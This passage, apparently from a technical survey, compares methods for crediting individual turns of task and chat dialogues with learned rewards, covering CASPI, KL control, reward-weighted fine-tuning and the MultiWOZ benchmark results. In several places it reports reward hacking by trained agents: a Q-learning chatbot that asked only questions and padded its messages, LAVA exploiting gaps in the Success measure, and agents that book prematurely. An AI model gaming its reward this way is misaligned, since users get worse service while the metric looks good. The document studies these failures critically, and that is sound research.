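They saw this happen in open-ended chat, using 45,179 pairs of messages and replies from people talking to earlier chatbots. Their rewards came from signals such as laughter, positive sentiment and whether the bot asked questions, which they checked against users' votes. A bot trained with ordinary offline Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible word, learned to ask only questions and to make every message as long as possible. Some questions made no sense, such as "where did you say to me?"

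One remedy is to make the estimates of future reward pessimistic. Jaques and colleagues ran the network that produces these estimates several times, switching off different randomly chosen parts each time, and kept the lowest estimate. Suppose five runs score a recorded reply at 0.12, 0.13, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.14, and an unrecorded one at 0.02, 0.30, 0.11, 0.25 and 0.17. The unrecorded reply has the higher average, 0.17 against 0.13, but its lowest score is 0.02 against 0.12, so a pessimistic learner chooses the recorded reply.

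This works only if the runs disagree about the replies that the model overrates. All five might give the same high score to a reply that contains an invented reference number.

The other remedy is KL control, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference model, in this case a language model trained on ordinary conversation. For each word, the learner receives its reward divided by a constant, plus log p − log π, where p and π are the word's probabilities under the reference model and the policy. If the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the penalty is about 6.2.

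CASPI's limit measures the divergence in the opposite direction, which changes what it prevents. Suppose 75% of clerks ask for the day, 24% guess it and 1% list every train:

| New policy | Divergence in CASPI's direction | Divergence in the KL-control direction |
|---|---|---|
| Asks 90%, guesses 9%, lists 1% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Always asks | Infinite | 0.29 |
| Gives a reply no clerk gave 10% of the time, otherwise acts like the clerks | 0.11 | Infinite |

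CASPI's version strongly discourages the policy from abandoning anything the clerks did, even guessing the day, but only mildly discourages new replies. The KL-control version does the reverse, so it protects better against errors outside the log. Models rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the infinite values are very large but finite.

Jaques and colleagues then had 80 people chat with the bots and rate them on five seven-point scales. These are the total ratings:

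| Bot | Total rating (95% margin) |
|---|---|
| Language model with no reward training | 16.03 (±1.93) |
| KL control | 12.18 (±1.59) |
| Q-learning with pessimism | 9.38 (±1.31) |
| Q-learning alone | 8.70 (±0.97) |

Pessimism alone made little difference, and KL control helped much more. The KL-control bot drew more of the user reactions it was trained to seek, but people still preferred the bot with no reward training, largely because the reward-trained bots repeated themselves. KL control prevented nonsense by keeping the bot close to ordinary language, but the rewards were still a poor description of a pleasant conversation.

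Researchers are still developing such remedies. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), a study of offline preference learning, lists several from the previous two years. STAR regularises the margins between preferred and rejected behaviour. DTR discourages policies from joining pieces of different recordings into a sequence that never occurred. Other methods train against the worst case among several plausible models.

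*Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), which trains a model to answer online reviews, argues that preference training with a KL penalty can be too conservative. The penalty discourages the policy from using a rare but excellent reply more often, even if the log contains enough examples to judge it. The paper proposes a constraint that estimates which replies the data support and leaves the policy freer to choose among them.

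### Reward-weighted fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have recently returned to reward-weighted imitation to train much larger models. In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) weight every reply in a conversation by one reward for the whole conversation. The figures below come from the first version of this work, *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*.

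That version also justifies the method mathematically, because any policy that improves on the original policy's weighted objective also improves on its expected reward. To see why, let u be a conversation's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the original policy, which produced the data. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, the weighted objective plus a constant never exceeds the new policy's true expected reward, and the two are equal when the policies are the same.

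The result requires non-negative rewards and exact averages, but a finite log provides only estimates of those averages. The bound also becomes looser as the policies diverge. If the new policy doubles the probability of each reply in a four-turn conversation, u is 16 but 1 + log u is only 3.8. Still, this guarantee is clearer than CASPI's because it applies to the loss the researchers minimise.

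For each of six sets of questions, they generated 500 tasks and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each one three times. In each three-step conversation, a scripted user asked for a solution, encouraged the model to think harder and then asked for a final answer. The reward was GPT-4o's 0-to-10 rating of the conversation, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The experiments tested two ways to weight each attempt. ReFit uses the attempt's reward as its weight. SWiFt first subtracts the average reward of the three attempts at the same task, then divides by their standard deviation. For rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, ReFit gives the three attempts similar weights, so training is close to plain copying. SWiFt gives them weights of 1, 0 and −1, so training makes the worst attempt less likely.

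These are the percentages of correct final answers on three of the sets, when the model gave its reasoning before answering:

| Training | ARC (science questions) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | CoSQL (database queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 36.3 | 20.0 |
| Imitating only the best conversations | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| Step-by-step DPO | 64.0 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| ReFit | 78.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
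| SWiFt | 79.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

The standard errors for the trained models are 2 to 5 points, so only the ARC results clearly favour reward weighting over imitating the best conversations. Across all six sets, with and without written reasoning, SWiFt had the highest accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons. In one comparison, it got only 9.7% of tutoring problems right, compared with 21.0% for ordinary DPO.

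Accuracy and reward sometimes moved in opposite directions. On CoSQL, SWiFt raised accuracy from 20% to 65%, but GPT-4o's average rating, which training was supposed to maximise, fell from 5.65 to 4.87. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the model learning to state the final answer in the expected form, which could affect the answer checker's result more than GPT-4o's rating.

SWiFt's negative weights can cause problems with a fixed log. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal and colleagues, 2025) finds that training on another policy's data works better when it relies more on positive rewards than on negative ones. A high reward gives the policy a specific reply to imitate, but a negative reward only makes a reply less likely, and the lost probability may go to replies that the log doesn't contain. CASPI's positive rewards avoid this problem, although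 they can't directly make a bad reply less likely.

The study doesn't test per-turn rewards, because all three replies in a conversation get the same weight. A learned per-turn reward would fit easily into the same training code, but these results don't show whether it would help. The scripted user also continues the same way whatever the model writes, much like the logged users in MultiWOZ.

### Rewards for questions in court

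Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used much longer dialogues in *Reward-on-the-Line*. They trained agents to play a justice in US Supreme Court oral arguments, using 1,608 cases from 2010 to 2020 averaging 199 turns each. Every turn has a reward, but the researchers wrote the formula themselves instead of learning it from preferences. The formula adds together scores for how closely the justice's words resemble the final decision, the cited laws and the subject of the case, for how emotionally charged the attorney's answer is, and for whether the justice's next question stays on the subject.

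Llama 3 proposes several questions for each agent to ask, and a Q-network chooses the one with the highest expected reward. To prepare the agents for unfamiliar areas of law, Lin and colleagues trained several Q-networks from different starting points and measured how often the networks chose the same question. Agreement in the training area had a correlation of 0.96 with agreement in other areas. The researchers fitted a straight line with slope k and intercept b to this relationship, multiplied every reward by k, added b to the reward for the last turn, and trained again.

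On other areas of law, the chosen questions had an average overlap score of 0.75 with what the justices asked, compared with 0.73 for the same learner without the adjustment. In a second test, on bargaining over second-hand goods, the scores were 0.72 with the adjustment and 0.66 without it. Lin and colleagues give no margins of error. A language model also compared the courtroom agents' questions directly. Against two of the four rivals, it judged the adjusted agent's style worse more often than better.

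The adjustment shouldn't change which question is best. The researchers don't discount later rewards, so multiplying every reward by a positive k and adding b at the end turns each expected total Q into kQ + b, which keeps the questions in the same order. Any real improvement must come from a side effect, such as a change in the size of the training steps. A pessimistic version would lower the reward more for questions on which the networks disagree, whereas lowering all the rewards together treats well-supported and poorly supported questions alike.

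## What the experiments on task dialogues show

The main tests of CASPI and its successor add a learned reward to an existing dialogue system and score the result on MultiWOZ 2.0. They date from 2021 to 2023, and newer systems have since scored higher. The natural baseline is MinTL, which is based on BART, because its training is equivalent to reward-weighted imitation with a reward of 1 for every turn.

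| System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL | 84.88 | 74.91 | 17.89 | 97.78 |
| CASPI, original paper (median of five runs) | 94.59 | 85.59 | 17.96 | 108.05 |
| CASPI, later re-run (mean of five runs) | 91.37 | 82.80 | 17.70 | 104.78 |
| RewardNet, groups of three dialogues | 92.77 | 84.28 | 17.74 | 106.27 |
| RewardMLE, groups of five dialogues | 91.49 | 83.38 | 18.97 | 106.40 |
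| RewardNet with Gumbel-softmax | 92.63 | 84.32 | 18.35 | 106.83 |

Most of the improvement is in Inform and Success, while BLEU changes little. This fits weighted imitation, since the policy still copies the clerks' replies and only the weight given to each reply changes. Ramachandran and colleagues also applied CASPI to DAMD, the small model with no pretraining, and report a combined score of 100.68, up from 83.55 for DAMD alone. Training DAMD on several acceptable actions for each situation had raised its score only to 88.30.

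These systems predict the belief state as well as the reply, so some of the gain could come from tracking the user's wishes more accurately. In the first version of their paper, Ramachandran and colleagues include a second test that supplies the correct belief state. In that test, DAMD scores 102.15 and CASPI's version scores 111.15, which suggests that the learned reward also improves the replies.

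### Re-running the systems

Feng and colleagues ran CASPI's published code with five random seeds. The best run scored 105.81, below the median reported in the original paper. The median of the new runs was 105.03, about three points below the original median, so reporting a median instead of a mean explains little of the gap.

Feng and colleagues took MinTL's score from its original paper rather than re-running the system, so the apparent gain of seven points also includes any differences in code and tuning. Such differences can be large. GALAXY, a later dialogue system, has a published score of 110.35, but when Feng and colleagues ran it with their five seeds, it averaged 104.46 and ranged from 100.07 to 109.47.

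They then trained GALAXY with their learned rewards, using the same seeds. The average score rose to 106.57 with RewardNet and 107.73 with RewardMLE, and each version beat plain GALAXY on four of the five seeds. This comparison is fairer than the one with MinTL because one team ran the same system with and without the reward. It suggests a gain of two or three points for a strong system, but plain GALAXY's scores vary too much for five runs to measure the gain precisely. Both versions also used Gumbel-softmax to train on new replies, so re-weighting the log may account for only part of the gain.

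The comparison with MinTL has another weakness. MinTL's training loss has one part for the belief state and another for the reply, and the later methods multiply only the reply part by the reward. In the train booking, the learned rewards average 0.11. If that is typical and each turn's weight is its own reward, the later methods give the reply part about a ninth of the weight it has in MinTL, relative to the belief-state part. That change could affect the results even if every turn had the same reward.

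Feng and colleagues found that their systems tracked the belief state more accurately than two competing systems. They suggest that a better reward helps the two parts train together, but the lower weight on replies could also explain the improvement. Training with a constant reward of 0.11 would separate the two explanations, and shuffling the learned rewards among turns would be a further control, but neither team reports either test.

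### Results with 5, 10 and 20% of the data

The gains over MinTL are mostly larger when there are fewer conversations to learn from. These are the combined scores, with CASPI in its all-or-nothing version of Success:

| Training data | MinTL | CASPI | RewardNet | RewardMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 420 dialogues) | 82.2 | 92.9 | 87.1 | 90.5 |
| 10% | 87.9 | 100.1 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| 20% | 88.5 | 102.4 | 99.8 | 100.2 |

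Trained on a tenth of the data, CASPI had a higher Success rate than MinTL trained on all of it (78.58 against 74.91), but a lower BLEU score (14.48 against 17.89). It therefore completed more tasks, in wording less like the clerks'.

One likely reason for the large gains is that the scoring program uses the user's goal and the database, while plain copying of replies uses neither. This extra information should help most when conversations are scarce.

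CASPI's lead over the two newer methods in this table is less informative because its scores come from the original paper, and Feng and colleagues did not re-run it on the smaller datasets. When they re-ran it on the full data, it scored about three points below the original result. A similar gap on the smaller datasets would remove most of CASPI's lead.

In the test that supplies the correct belief state, CASPI's combined score was 111.2 with all the data, 107.0 with 75%, 101.6 with half and 94.9 with a quarter. Cutting the data to a quarter lowered Inform by only about five points but Success by 19. With less data, the system still found suitable hotels and trains but more often left out details the user had requested.

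### Comparing more than two dialogues

RewardNet scored 106.27, 1.5 points above the CASPI re-run, but it also uses a different reward network. To isolate the effect of group size, Feng and colleagues kept their own network and varied the number of dialogues in each comparison. Larger groups could outperform pairs with either loss, and the advantage was clearer with RewardMLE.

This makes sense because RewardMLE discards the scores and learns only which of two dialogues ranked higher. A pair gives it one such comparison, while a ranking of five dialogues gives it ten. RewardNet already learns from how far apart two dialogues' scores are, so adding a third dialogue helps it less. The researchers conclude that the best number of dialogues to compare at once depends on how accurate the scores are.

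Training on new replies with Gumbel-softmax added 0.56 points to RewardNet and 0.14 to RewardMLE. These gains are small, given that the five runs of RewardNet with Gumbel-softmax ranged from 105.01 to 109.04. Both final methods still beat CASPI on every seed, and the smallest margin was 0.15 points.

On MultiWOZ 2.1, which has corrected annotations, CASPI averaged 105.40 and the two final methods averaged 106.62 and 107.11, though CASPI beat both on one seed. The newer methods probably improve on CASPI by a point or two, but CASPI had already achieved most of the gain over MinTL.

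### Ratings by ten people

Both teams also asked people to rate replies, which gives a check that doesn't depend on the scoring program. Ramachandran and colleagues chose 100 turns at random from the test set and showed ten people the conversation so far, followed by each system's reply. The raters, who didn't know which system had written which reply, scored each one from 1 to 5 for fluency and for appropriateness, meaning whether it suited the conversation.

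CASPI's version of MinTL had the highest average appropriateness score. Its fluency was similar to that of plain MinTL and SimpleTOD, a system based on GPT-2. Feng and colleagues had ten raters score 50 turns on the same two scales. Their system scored higher on both than CASPI and GPT-Critic, an offline-trained system from 2022.

These results make it less likely that the learned rewards merely exploit flaws in the automatic score. However, the raters saw one reply at a time and did not use the systems, so they could notice an odd question but not that a system needed six turns for a task that should take four.

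The raters may also have been unable to check the facts. In the example of rating material that Ramachandran and colleagues give, placeholders replace hotel names, areas and prices. A rater could judge whether it made sense to offer a hotel at that point, but not whether the hotel had the free parking the user wanted.

### Early bookings, long replies and LAVA

LAVA did well on the automatic measures, but the ten people in CASPI's study rated it poorly. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) trained LAVA directly on Success. For each reply, the system picks a compressed code, called a latent action, and turns it into words. In training, it answers every user message in a logged dialogue, and a program checks whether the dialogue passes Success. REINFORCE then uses that one result to update the model on all the replies.

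With the correct belief state supplied, this training raised Success from 57.96 to 83.38 but lowered BLEU from about 18 to 12. When Lubis and colleagues rescored the system with a newer script, its Success rate was 94.8, compared with 82.28 for the human clerks' replies. The system may supply requested details more reliably than the clerks, but its lower BLEU and poor ratings suggest that it doesn't give better service. The researchers warn that the logged user's messages stay the same whatever the system replies, and call for tests with real users.

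LAVA's combined score without the correct belief state is about 98.8, slightly higher than MinTL's. Ramachandran and colleagues suspect that LAVA exploits gaps in the Success measure, and treat low BLEU as a warning sign.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a dialogue system and a simulated user on Success. One reply began "Cote is cb21uf", which gives a restaurant's name and postcode but barely makes sense as a sentence. Their automatic fluency score worsened from 0.79 to 0.87 (lower is better). However, that measure gives better scores to stock phrases, and the human-written test dialogues scored much worse, at 1.44.

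Adding fluency to the reward did not reliably solve the problem. In five runs with different seeds, Success ranged from 79.6 to 96.9, whereas training on Success alone gave 95.7 to 98.5.

CASPI is less prone to this kind of failure because its score M includes BLEU and its policy imitates recorded replies. But its "greedy" agents still book too early, and its "cautious" agents give details nobody requested. The automatic test may miss these errors. If an agent books a taxi before it knows the destination, the logged user can still supply the destination in the next message, as if the agent had asked for it.

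Ramachandran and colleagues suggest that relatively high Inform and Success with low BLEU may indicate a greedy agent. They saw greedy behaviour mostly with small datasets, where this sign is hard to use because CASPI and plain MinTL had similar BLEU scores. With 5 to 20% of the data, CASPI scored between 13.3 and 15.2, and plain MinTL scored between 13.0 and 15.5. A developer would need to check the replies, for example by counting bookings made before the user has given all the necessary details.

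Like CASPI, GPT-Critic can book early. Feng and colleagues show a dialogue in which a user asks for a room for six people at a particular guesthouse. GPT-Critic announces a successful booking at once, while CASPI first asks how many nights the user will stay.

The same dialogue shows how a reasonable outcome can look wrong when compared with the log. After the user gives the dates, GPT-Critic again reports a booking, while the human clerk says that the booking failed. Feng and colleagues mark GPT-Critic's reply as a divergence from the correct dialogue. The logged user then asks to try another hotel, which makes sense only after a failed booking, so even a system that had booked the room would appear to misunderstand the conversation.

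### Forty comparisons by a person

In one experiment, Ramachandran and colleagues used human preferences to help train the reward. They trained two CASPI versions of MinTL with different random seeds, each on 5% of the training data. Both models then replied to the users in 40 training dialogues, and a person scored the two versions of each dialogue relative to each other.

The two versions have the same goal, so a preference between them doesn't reflect the task's difficulty. Most of the pairs that CASPI draws automatically have different goals.

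The team then trained the reward network on examples drawn at random from either the human comparisons or the automatic ones. They used this reward to train a new model on the original 5% of the data, and three people rated it on 24 test dialogues.

Before this change, the model trained on 5% of the data beat the fully trained DAMD on Inform and Success, but people rated its replies poorly for appropriateness. With the mixed reward, its replies became more fluent and more appropriate, and their appropriateness was comparable to that of DAMD's replies. The automatic score evidently did not measure something that people cared about, and the human comparisons may have supplied some of it.

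The experiment is too small to show how much they supplied. If all three people rated every dialogue, each model received 72 ratings on each scale. Assuming a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models is about 0.33 points if all the ratings are independent, and about 0.57 if the three raters always agree about a dialogue.

Those margins cover only uncertainty in the ratings, but results also vary randomly between training runs. The researchers retrained one model with human labels and do not report retraining another without them, so some of the improvement could come from that random variation.

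The 40 human comparisons may also have had too much influence. If half the examples came from the human set, 10,000 draws would include each one about 125 times. The network might then memorise one person's choices without learning a rule that applies to other dialogues.

The experiment shows that human and automatic labels can train the same reward network, but it does not show how many human comparisons a useful reward needs. The researchers also do not report the turn rewards before and after the change, which might have revealed whether the human judgements lowered the reward for booking too early.

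### One benchmark, many scores

Published MultiWOZ scores for the same system vary enough to make comparisons between papers risky. The dialogue system UBAR has a combined score of 94.27 in a table in *ESAinsTOD* (Teng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 98.56 in a table by Feng and colleagues, and 106.45 in a reimplementation by Cheng and colleagues. This 12-point spread is larger than the gap between MinTL's score and CASPI's original result.

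Some of the variation in scores comes from how the test is run. Teng and colleagues scored their own system twice, changing only the earlier replies it saw in the conversation. Replacing the system's own replies with the clerk's lowered its score from 112.18 to 106.77 and its Success from 87.1 to 81.6. They explain that the system bases its decisions on what it did earlier, so inserting someone else's actions disrupts its plan. The 5.4-point difference in score is more than twice the gap between the CASPI re-run and the best listed variant of RewardNet.

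Nekvinda and Dušek point to inconsistent preprocessing and reporting as another source of variation, and criticise the benchmark's under-specified measures and rigid database.

The benchmark can still be useful for comparing systems under the same conditions. In the table Zhang and colleagues compiled for their system DarwinTOD, the dialogue systems MinTL, UBAR, BORT and GALAXY score between 9 and 11 points lower on version 2.2 of the data than on version 2.0, but their order does not change. The ranking of systems with widely different scores may therefore be reliable even when the absolute scores are not.

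Even with a consistent script, training and testing would overlap, because CASPI's labels come from essentially the same score that evaluates its policy. The test dialogues are separate from the training dialogues, so memorised answers aren't the problem. But if M scores a premature booking as a success, the reward network learns to reward it, and the final test also counts it as a success. The test shows that the method can improve the chosen score, but not whether that score is a good target.

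The fixed user messages add to this problem because they affect both the labels and the test. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether neighbouring messages fit together. It gave dialogues with logged users a coherence score of about 83 out of 100, and those with a simulated user 96 to 97. In one logged example, the system asks where a taxi should pick the user up, and the user replies with an arrival time.

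### Checking the turn rewards

Even a fair gain in the combined score would not show that the individual turn rewards are right. The evidence for those rewards is the train-booking example, where the confirmed booking gets the highest reward and the goodbye the lowest. A random ordering of the four rewards would produce this result one time in 12. Ramachandran and colleagues chose the example and did not ask other people to judge its turns.

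Feng and colleagues comment on individual replies in two sample dialogues but do not show the rewards those replies received. Researchers can also judge such replies quite differently. Feng and colleagues criticise CASPI for giving a postcode without asking whether the user needs anything else, whereas Ramachandran and colleagues treat pleasantries in the goodbye as contributing little to success.

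In a better check, several people would rank the replies in a few hundred dialogues by how much each one helped the user. Researchers could compare those rankings with the learned rewards and with a simple rule that credits any turn containing an offer or a booking. If the simple rule matched the rankings as well as the learned rewards did, the learned rewards would have added little.

*The Behavior Gap* (2025) uses a related check for an automatic evaluator of reply quality. It combines the evaluator's scores for all the replies in a MultiWOZ dialogue and compares the result with Success, calculated by the method of Nekvinda and Dušek. This can show whether the combined score is right, but not whether credit is divided correctly among the replies.

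### MultiWOZ in 2025 and 2026

Larger language models have now scored higher than CASPI without a learned per-turn reward. Teng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate the MultiWOZ training dialogues, and it scored 109.80. Their full method reached 112.18 by training on 11 datasets and giving the model explicit instructions and descriptions of each database. They didn't test whether a reward would improve the model further, so their results show only that a better starting model can raise the score at least as much as CASPI did.

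Zhang and colleagues' DarwinTOD keeps a collection of written strategies and revises them after failures or criticism, without fine-tuning the model. With GPT-5.1, it reached 99.1 on Inform and 96.2 on Success. The main experiments still take the next user message from the dataset, whatever the system has just said.

*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports 100% on both Inform and Success and leaves BLEU out of its overall score. Even the human clerks' replies score lower under the rules of Nekvinda and Dušek, so these measures can no longer meaningfully separate the best systems. A new per-turn reward could improve the service considerably while barely raising the score.

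Some researchers have therefore changed what they measure. *SpeakRL* uses a language model to judge whole dialogues on MultiWOZ 2.4 and repeats each experiment five times, because the results of both the system and the judge can vary between runs. It also counts the turns the system needs, which would show if an agent was prolonging conversations to collect more reward.

*ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, divides each dialogue into an initial request and two follow-ups. A program rejects clear failures, and a language model then labels each request as completed or not. An agent that completes two of the three scores two thirds. These labels narrow down where a dialogue went wrong, but each can cover several replies. The train booking would probably count as one request, so its four replies would share one label.

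## Other ways to credit single turns from a judgement of the whole

A developer can credit single turns without training a reward network on pairs of dialogues. One option is to collect a rating for each dialogue and split it among the turns. Another is to train the policy on preferences between whole dialogues, with no separate reward. A developer can also have a language model grade every turn. These approaches need different labels, and some of them need new conversations:

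| Approach | Labels | Is a fixed log enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Return decomposition | A numerical rating of each dialogue | Yes |
| Preference-based values | Preferences between whole dialogues | No, the policy has to hold new conversations |
| Direct preference optimisation | A better and a worse dialogue from the same opening | Yes |
| Checklists and graders | Criteria for each turn and a model to apply them | For grading, yes, but published methods also train on new replies |

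### Splitting one rating among the turns

Suppose the tourist rates the train booking 8 out of 10. Return decomposition trains a network to give each turn a reward so that the rewards add up to the rating. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, start from the squared error

L = E[(M(τ) − Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ))²]

where M(τ) is the rating. El Asri and colleagues used a similar loss for dialogue in 2016. If the rating comes from a scoring program, this loss uses the same information as CASPI, whose total reward also ends up proportional to the score.

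Giving each of the four replies 2 points fits the rating perfectly, and so does giving all 8 to the booking. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because there are far fewer ratings than turns. Their method, randomized return decomposition, picks K of the T turns at random, adds up their rewards and multiplies the sum by T/K to estimate the total. This saves computation in long dialogues and changes which split the network tends to learn.

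With CASPI's learned rewards for the booking and K = 2, the question and the goodbye give an estimated total of 0.17, while the offer and the booking give 0.72. The estimates average to the true total of 0.4456, but the squared error penalises their spread, here by 0.032. Equal rewards of 0.1114 would avoid this penalty, so the method favours even splits, most strongly at K = 1. If all dialogues have the same length, the best reward for a turn at K = 1 is the average rating of the dialogues that contain it, divided by T. This keeps the rewards stable when the ratings can't separate the turns, but the evenness comes from the method rather than the users.

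*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a network to predict the final result at every step, and rewards each step by the change in the prediction. Suppose a correct booking is worth 1, and clerks who ask for the day go on to make one 90% of the time. If the predictions after the four replies are 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1, the rewards are 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. Asking for the day gets almost all the credit, whereas CASPI gives the most to the booking.

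Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a dialogue's reward in this way leaves the best policy unchanged. They also prove that if the predictions are exact, the expected future reward is zero after every step. A policy can then choose a reply by its immediate reward alone. Feng and colleagues assume this when they set the discount factor to zero.

However, the researchers warn that later states can "explain away" the actions that caused a reward. If the tourist's last message thanks the clerk for the tickets, a network can predict a high rating from the thanks without using the booking.

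### Letting a language model split the rating

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) introduces LLM-GELI, which relies on a language model's general knowledge of conversation. The data come from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video conversations that average 159 turns and 31 minutes. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt.

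OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript and one participant's rating, and scores each of the other participant's utterances. The scores can be positive, negative or zero, and o3-mini is told to make them add up to the rating. For the train booking, it might give 2 points to the question, 2 to the offer, 4 to the booking and none to the goodbye. The researchers then train a small model based on BART to predict these scores from the text, using about 30,000 utterances. Finally, they train Llama 2 to write replies that the small model scores highly. This step uses about 100,000 positions in logged conversations, so the whole process works from a fixed log.

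A second version also gives o3-mini written descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice. The small model still receives only text. Crowd workers then read replies from several models and picked the best on each of nine criteria. These are the percentages for two of the criteria, on CANDOR and on SODA, a set of synthetic social dialogues that the researchers did not use for training:

| Training of Llama 2 | Would talk to again, CANDOR | Interesting, CANDOR | Would talk to again, SODA | Interesting, SODA |
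|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 16.3 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Randomized return decomposition | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| GELI, with hand-designed rewards for facial expressions | 23.3 | 19.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 20.0 | 18.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| LLM-GELI with nonverbal cues | 21.3 | 21.7 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Splitting the rating by regression alone made Llama 2 much worse, which is unsurprising when one rating has to cover roughly 80 utterances by one speaker. LLM-GELI did far better and roughly matched the older GELI without using a hand-designed reward. But the text-only version, the one a typical chat log could support, did worse on SODA than the model with no reward training. On a third dataset, of emotional-support conversations, raters found both versions more positive, but the share of replies they judged sensible fell from 92% to 83% for the text-only version and to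 77% for the other.

The researchers trained each reward model and each policy only once because they had limited compute, so their significance tests don't show whether another training run would give the same ranking. They also warn that small changes in the instructions to o3-mini can change the scores considerably.

They treat accurate totals as evidence that the reward is split well among turns. The small model's rewards added up to the rating with an average squared error of about 25, compared with 172 for randomized return decomposition and 286 for RUDDER. RUDDER did worse than always predicting the average rating, which gave an error of 245. But an accurate total doesn't show that the split is right, because moving 3 points from the booking to the goodbye would leave the total unchanged. In a more direct check of the split, the text-only version gave no higher rewards to utterances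 that drew a positive facial expression than to the rest.

Return decomposition is convenient when a log already contains a rating for each conversation, as many customer-service logs do. Comparisons are safer when raters use the scale differently. One tourist's 6 may be another's 8, but a judge who reads both dialogues applies the same standard to each. Comparisons can also correct mistaken assumptions about which turns matter. In LLM-GELI, the rating fixes only the total credit across turns, so if o3-mini gives too much credit to cheerful goodbyes, the ratings can't correct the error.

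### Valuing a reply by how the conversation ends

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compare whole conversations without using a reward. They first train a model on stored pairs of finished conversations. The model takes both conversations and outputs the probability that the first is better. Because it doesn't assign each conversation a total reward, it can represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of total rewards can do.

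The value of a reply is the probability that the finished conversation will beat another one by the same policy:

Q(hₜ, aₜ) = E[ P(τ ≻ τ′) | hₜ, aₜ ]

Here τ continues from the reply aₜ, while τ′ restarts from the beginning. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

Suppose a policy answers the tourist's first message by asking for the day half the time and listing every train the other half. If conversations that start with the question beat the policy's typical conversation 70% of the time, asking has a value of 0.7 and listing 0.3. If we ignore the penalty, one update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of asking from 50% to 60%. This method credits the question with everything that follows it, without dividing the result between the question and the booking.

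Lang and colleagues argue that people can't reliably judge a reply before they know what comes next. Answering a question directly usually looks better than asking for more details, but asking may lead to a better conversation if the system lacks the information to answer well. Similarly, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake until the sale closes.

To test this, they created Education Dialogue, in which one model teaches another a topic such as the periodic table. The student has a preferred way of learning that the teacher isn't told. Google's Gemini wrote the original conversations and, following a description of good teaching, labelled the preferences. In the final test, Gemini also judged 1,000 conversations for each pair of methods:

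| How often Gemini preferred the first method | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the whole conversation, against reward for single replies | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Preference-based values, against reward for the whole conversation | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The judge for single replies was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation, but that effect was evidently hard to predict. With the smaller model, however, judging whole conversations was only slightly better. The researchers acknowledge that the test measures agreement with Gemini, not with people. The test also doesn't include a reward like CASPI's, because the "whole conversation" baseline gives one reward at the end and doesn't divide it among turns.

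In a second test, a simulated car dealer tried to get the highest price. Learning from stored preferences gave an average price of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from training directly on the price. Training on a reward fitted to the same preferences gave 53.2.

The stored preferences can come from a log, but the policy then holds two new conversations for every comparison. For a train-booking service, that would require real or simulated tourists. If the simulation is good and the judges' preferences don't fit a single scale, this method has a clear advantage over a learned reward. With only a log, an explicit reward is more practical, because it can be used to re-weight the clerks' replies without predicting how a tourist would respond to different ones.

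### Turn rewards inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has no separate reward, but it can learn from a fixed log. Its usual form compares single replies. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), Truong, Pandey and colleagues write the version for whole trajectories:

L = −log σ( β log [π(τ⁺) / π_ref(τ⁺)] − β log [π(τ⁻) / π_ref(τ⁻)] )

Here τ⁺ is the better dialogue, τ⁻ the worse one, and π_ref the model before training. The function σ turns a difference into a probability, and β sets the scale. The probability of a dialogue is the product of the probabilities of its messages. The user's messages have the same probability under both models, so they cancel and leave a sum over the system's replies:

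β log [π(τ) / π_ref(τ)] = Σₜ β log [π(aₜ | hₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | hₜ)]

Each term on the right can serve as the reward for one turn. With these rewards, the loss is the Bradley-Terry model with the exponential link, and the policy replaces the reward network.

Suppose that training changes the probabilities of the four replies in the booking as follows, with β = 1:

| Reply | Before | After | Implicit reward |
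|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Offers a train | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Confirms the booking | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Says goodbye | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first dialogue's total is 1.10. In the second dialogue, the clerk thanks the tourist at turn 3 without booking anything, and training lowers the probability of that reply from 0.30 to 0.10. The reply's implicit reward is −1.10, which brings the second dialogue's total to −0.69. The model then gives the first dialogue an 86% probability of being better. CASPI could not assign the negative reward, because its sigmoid outputs only positive values.

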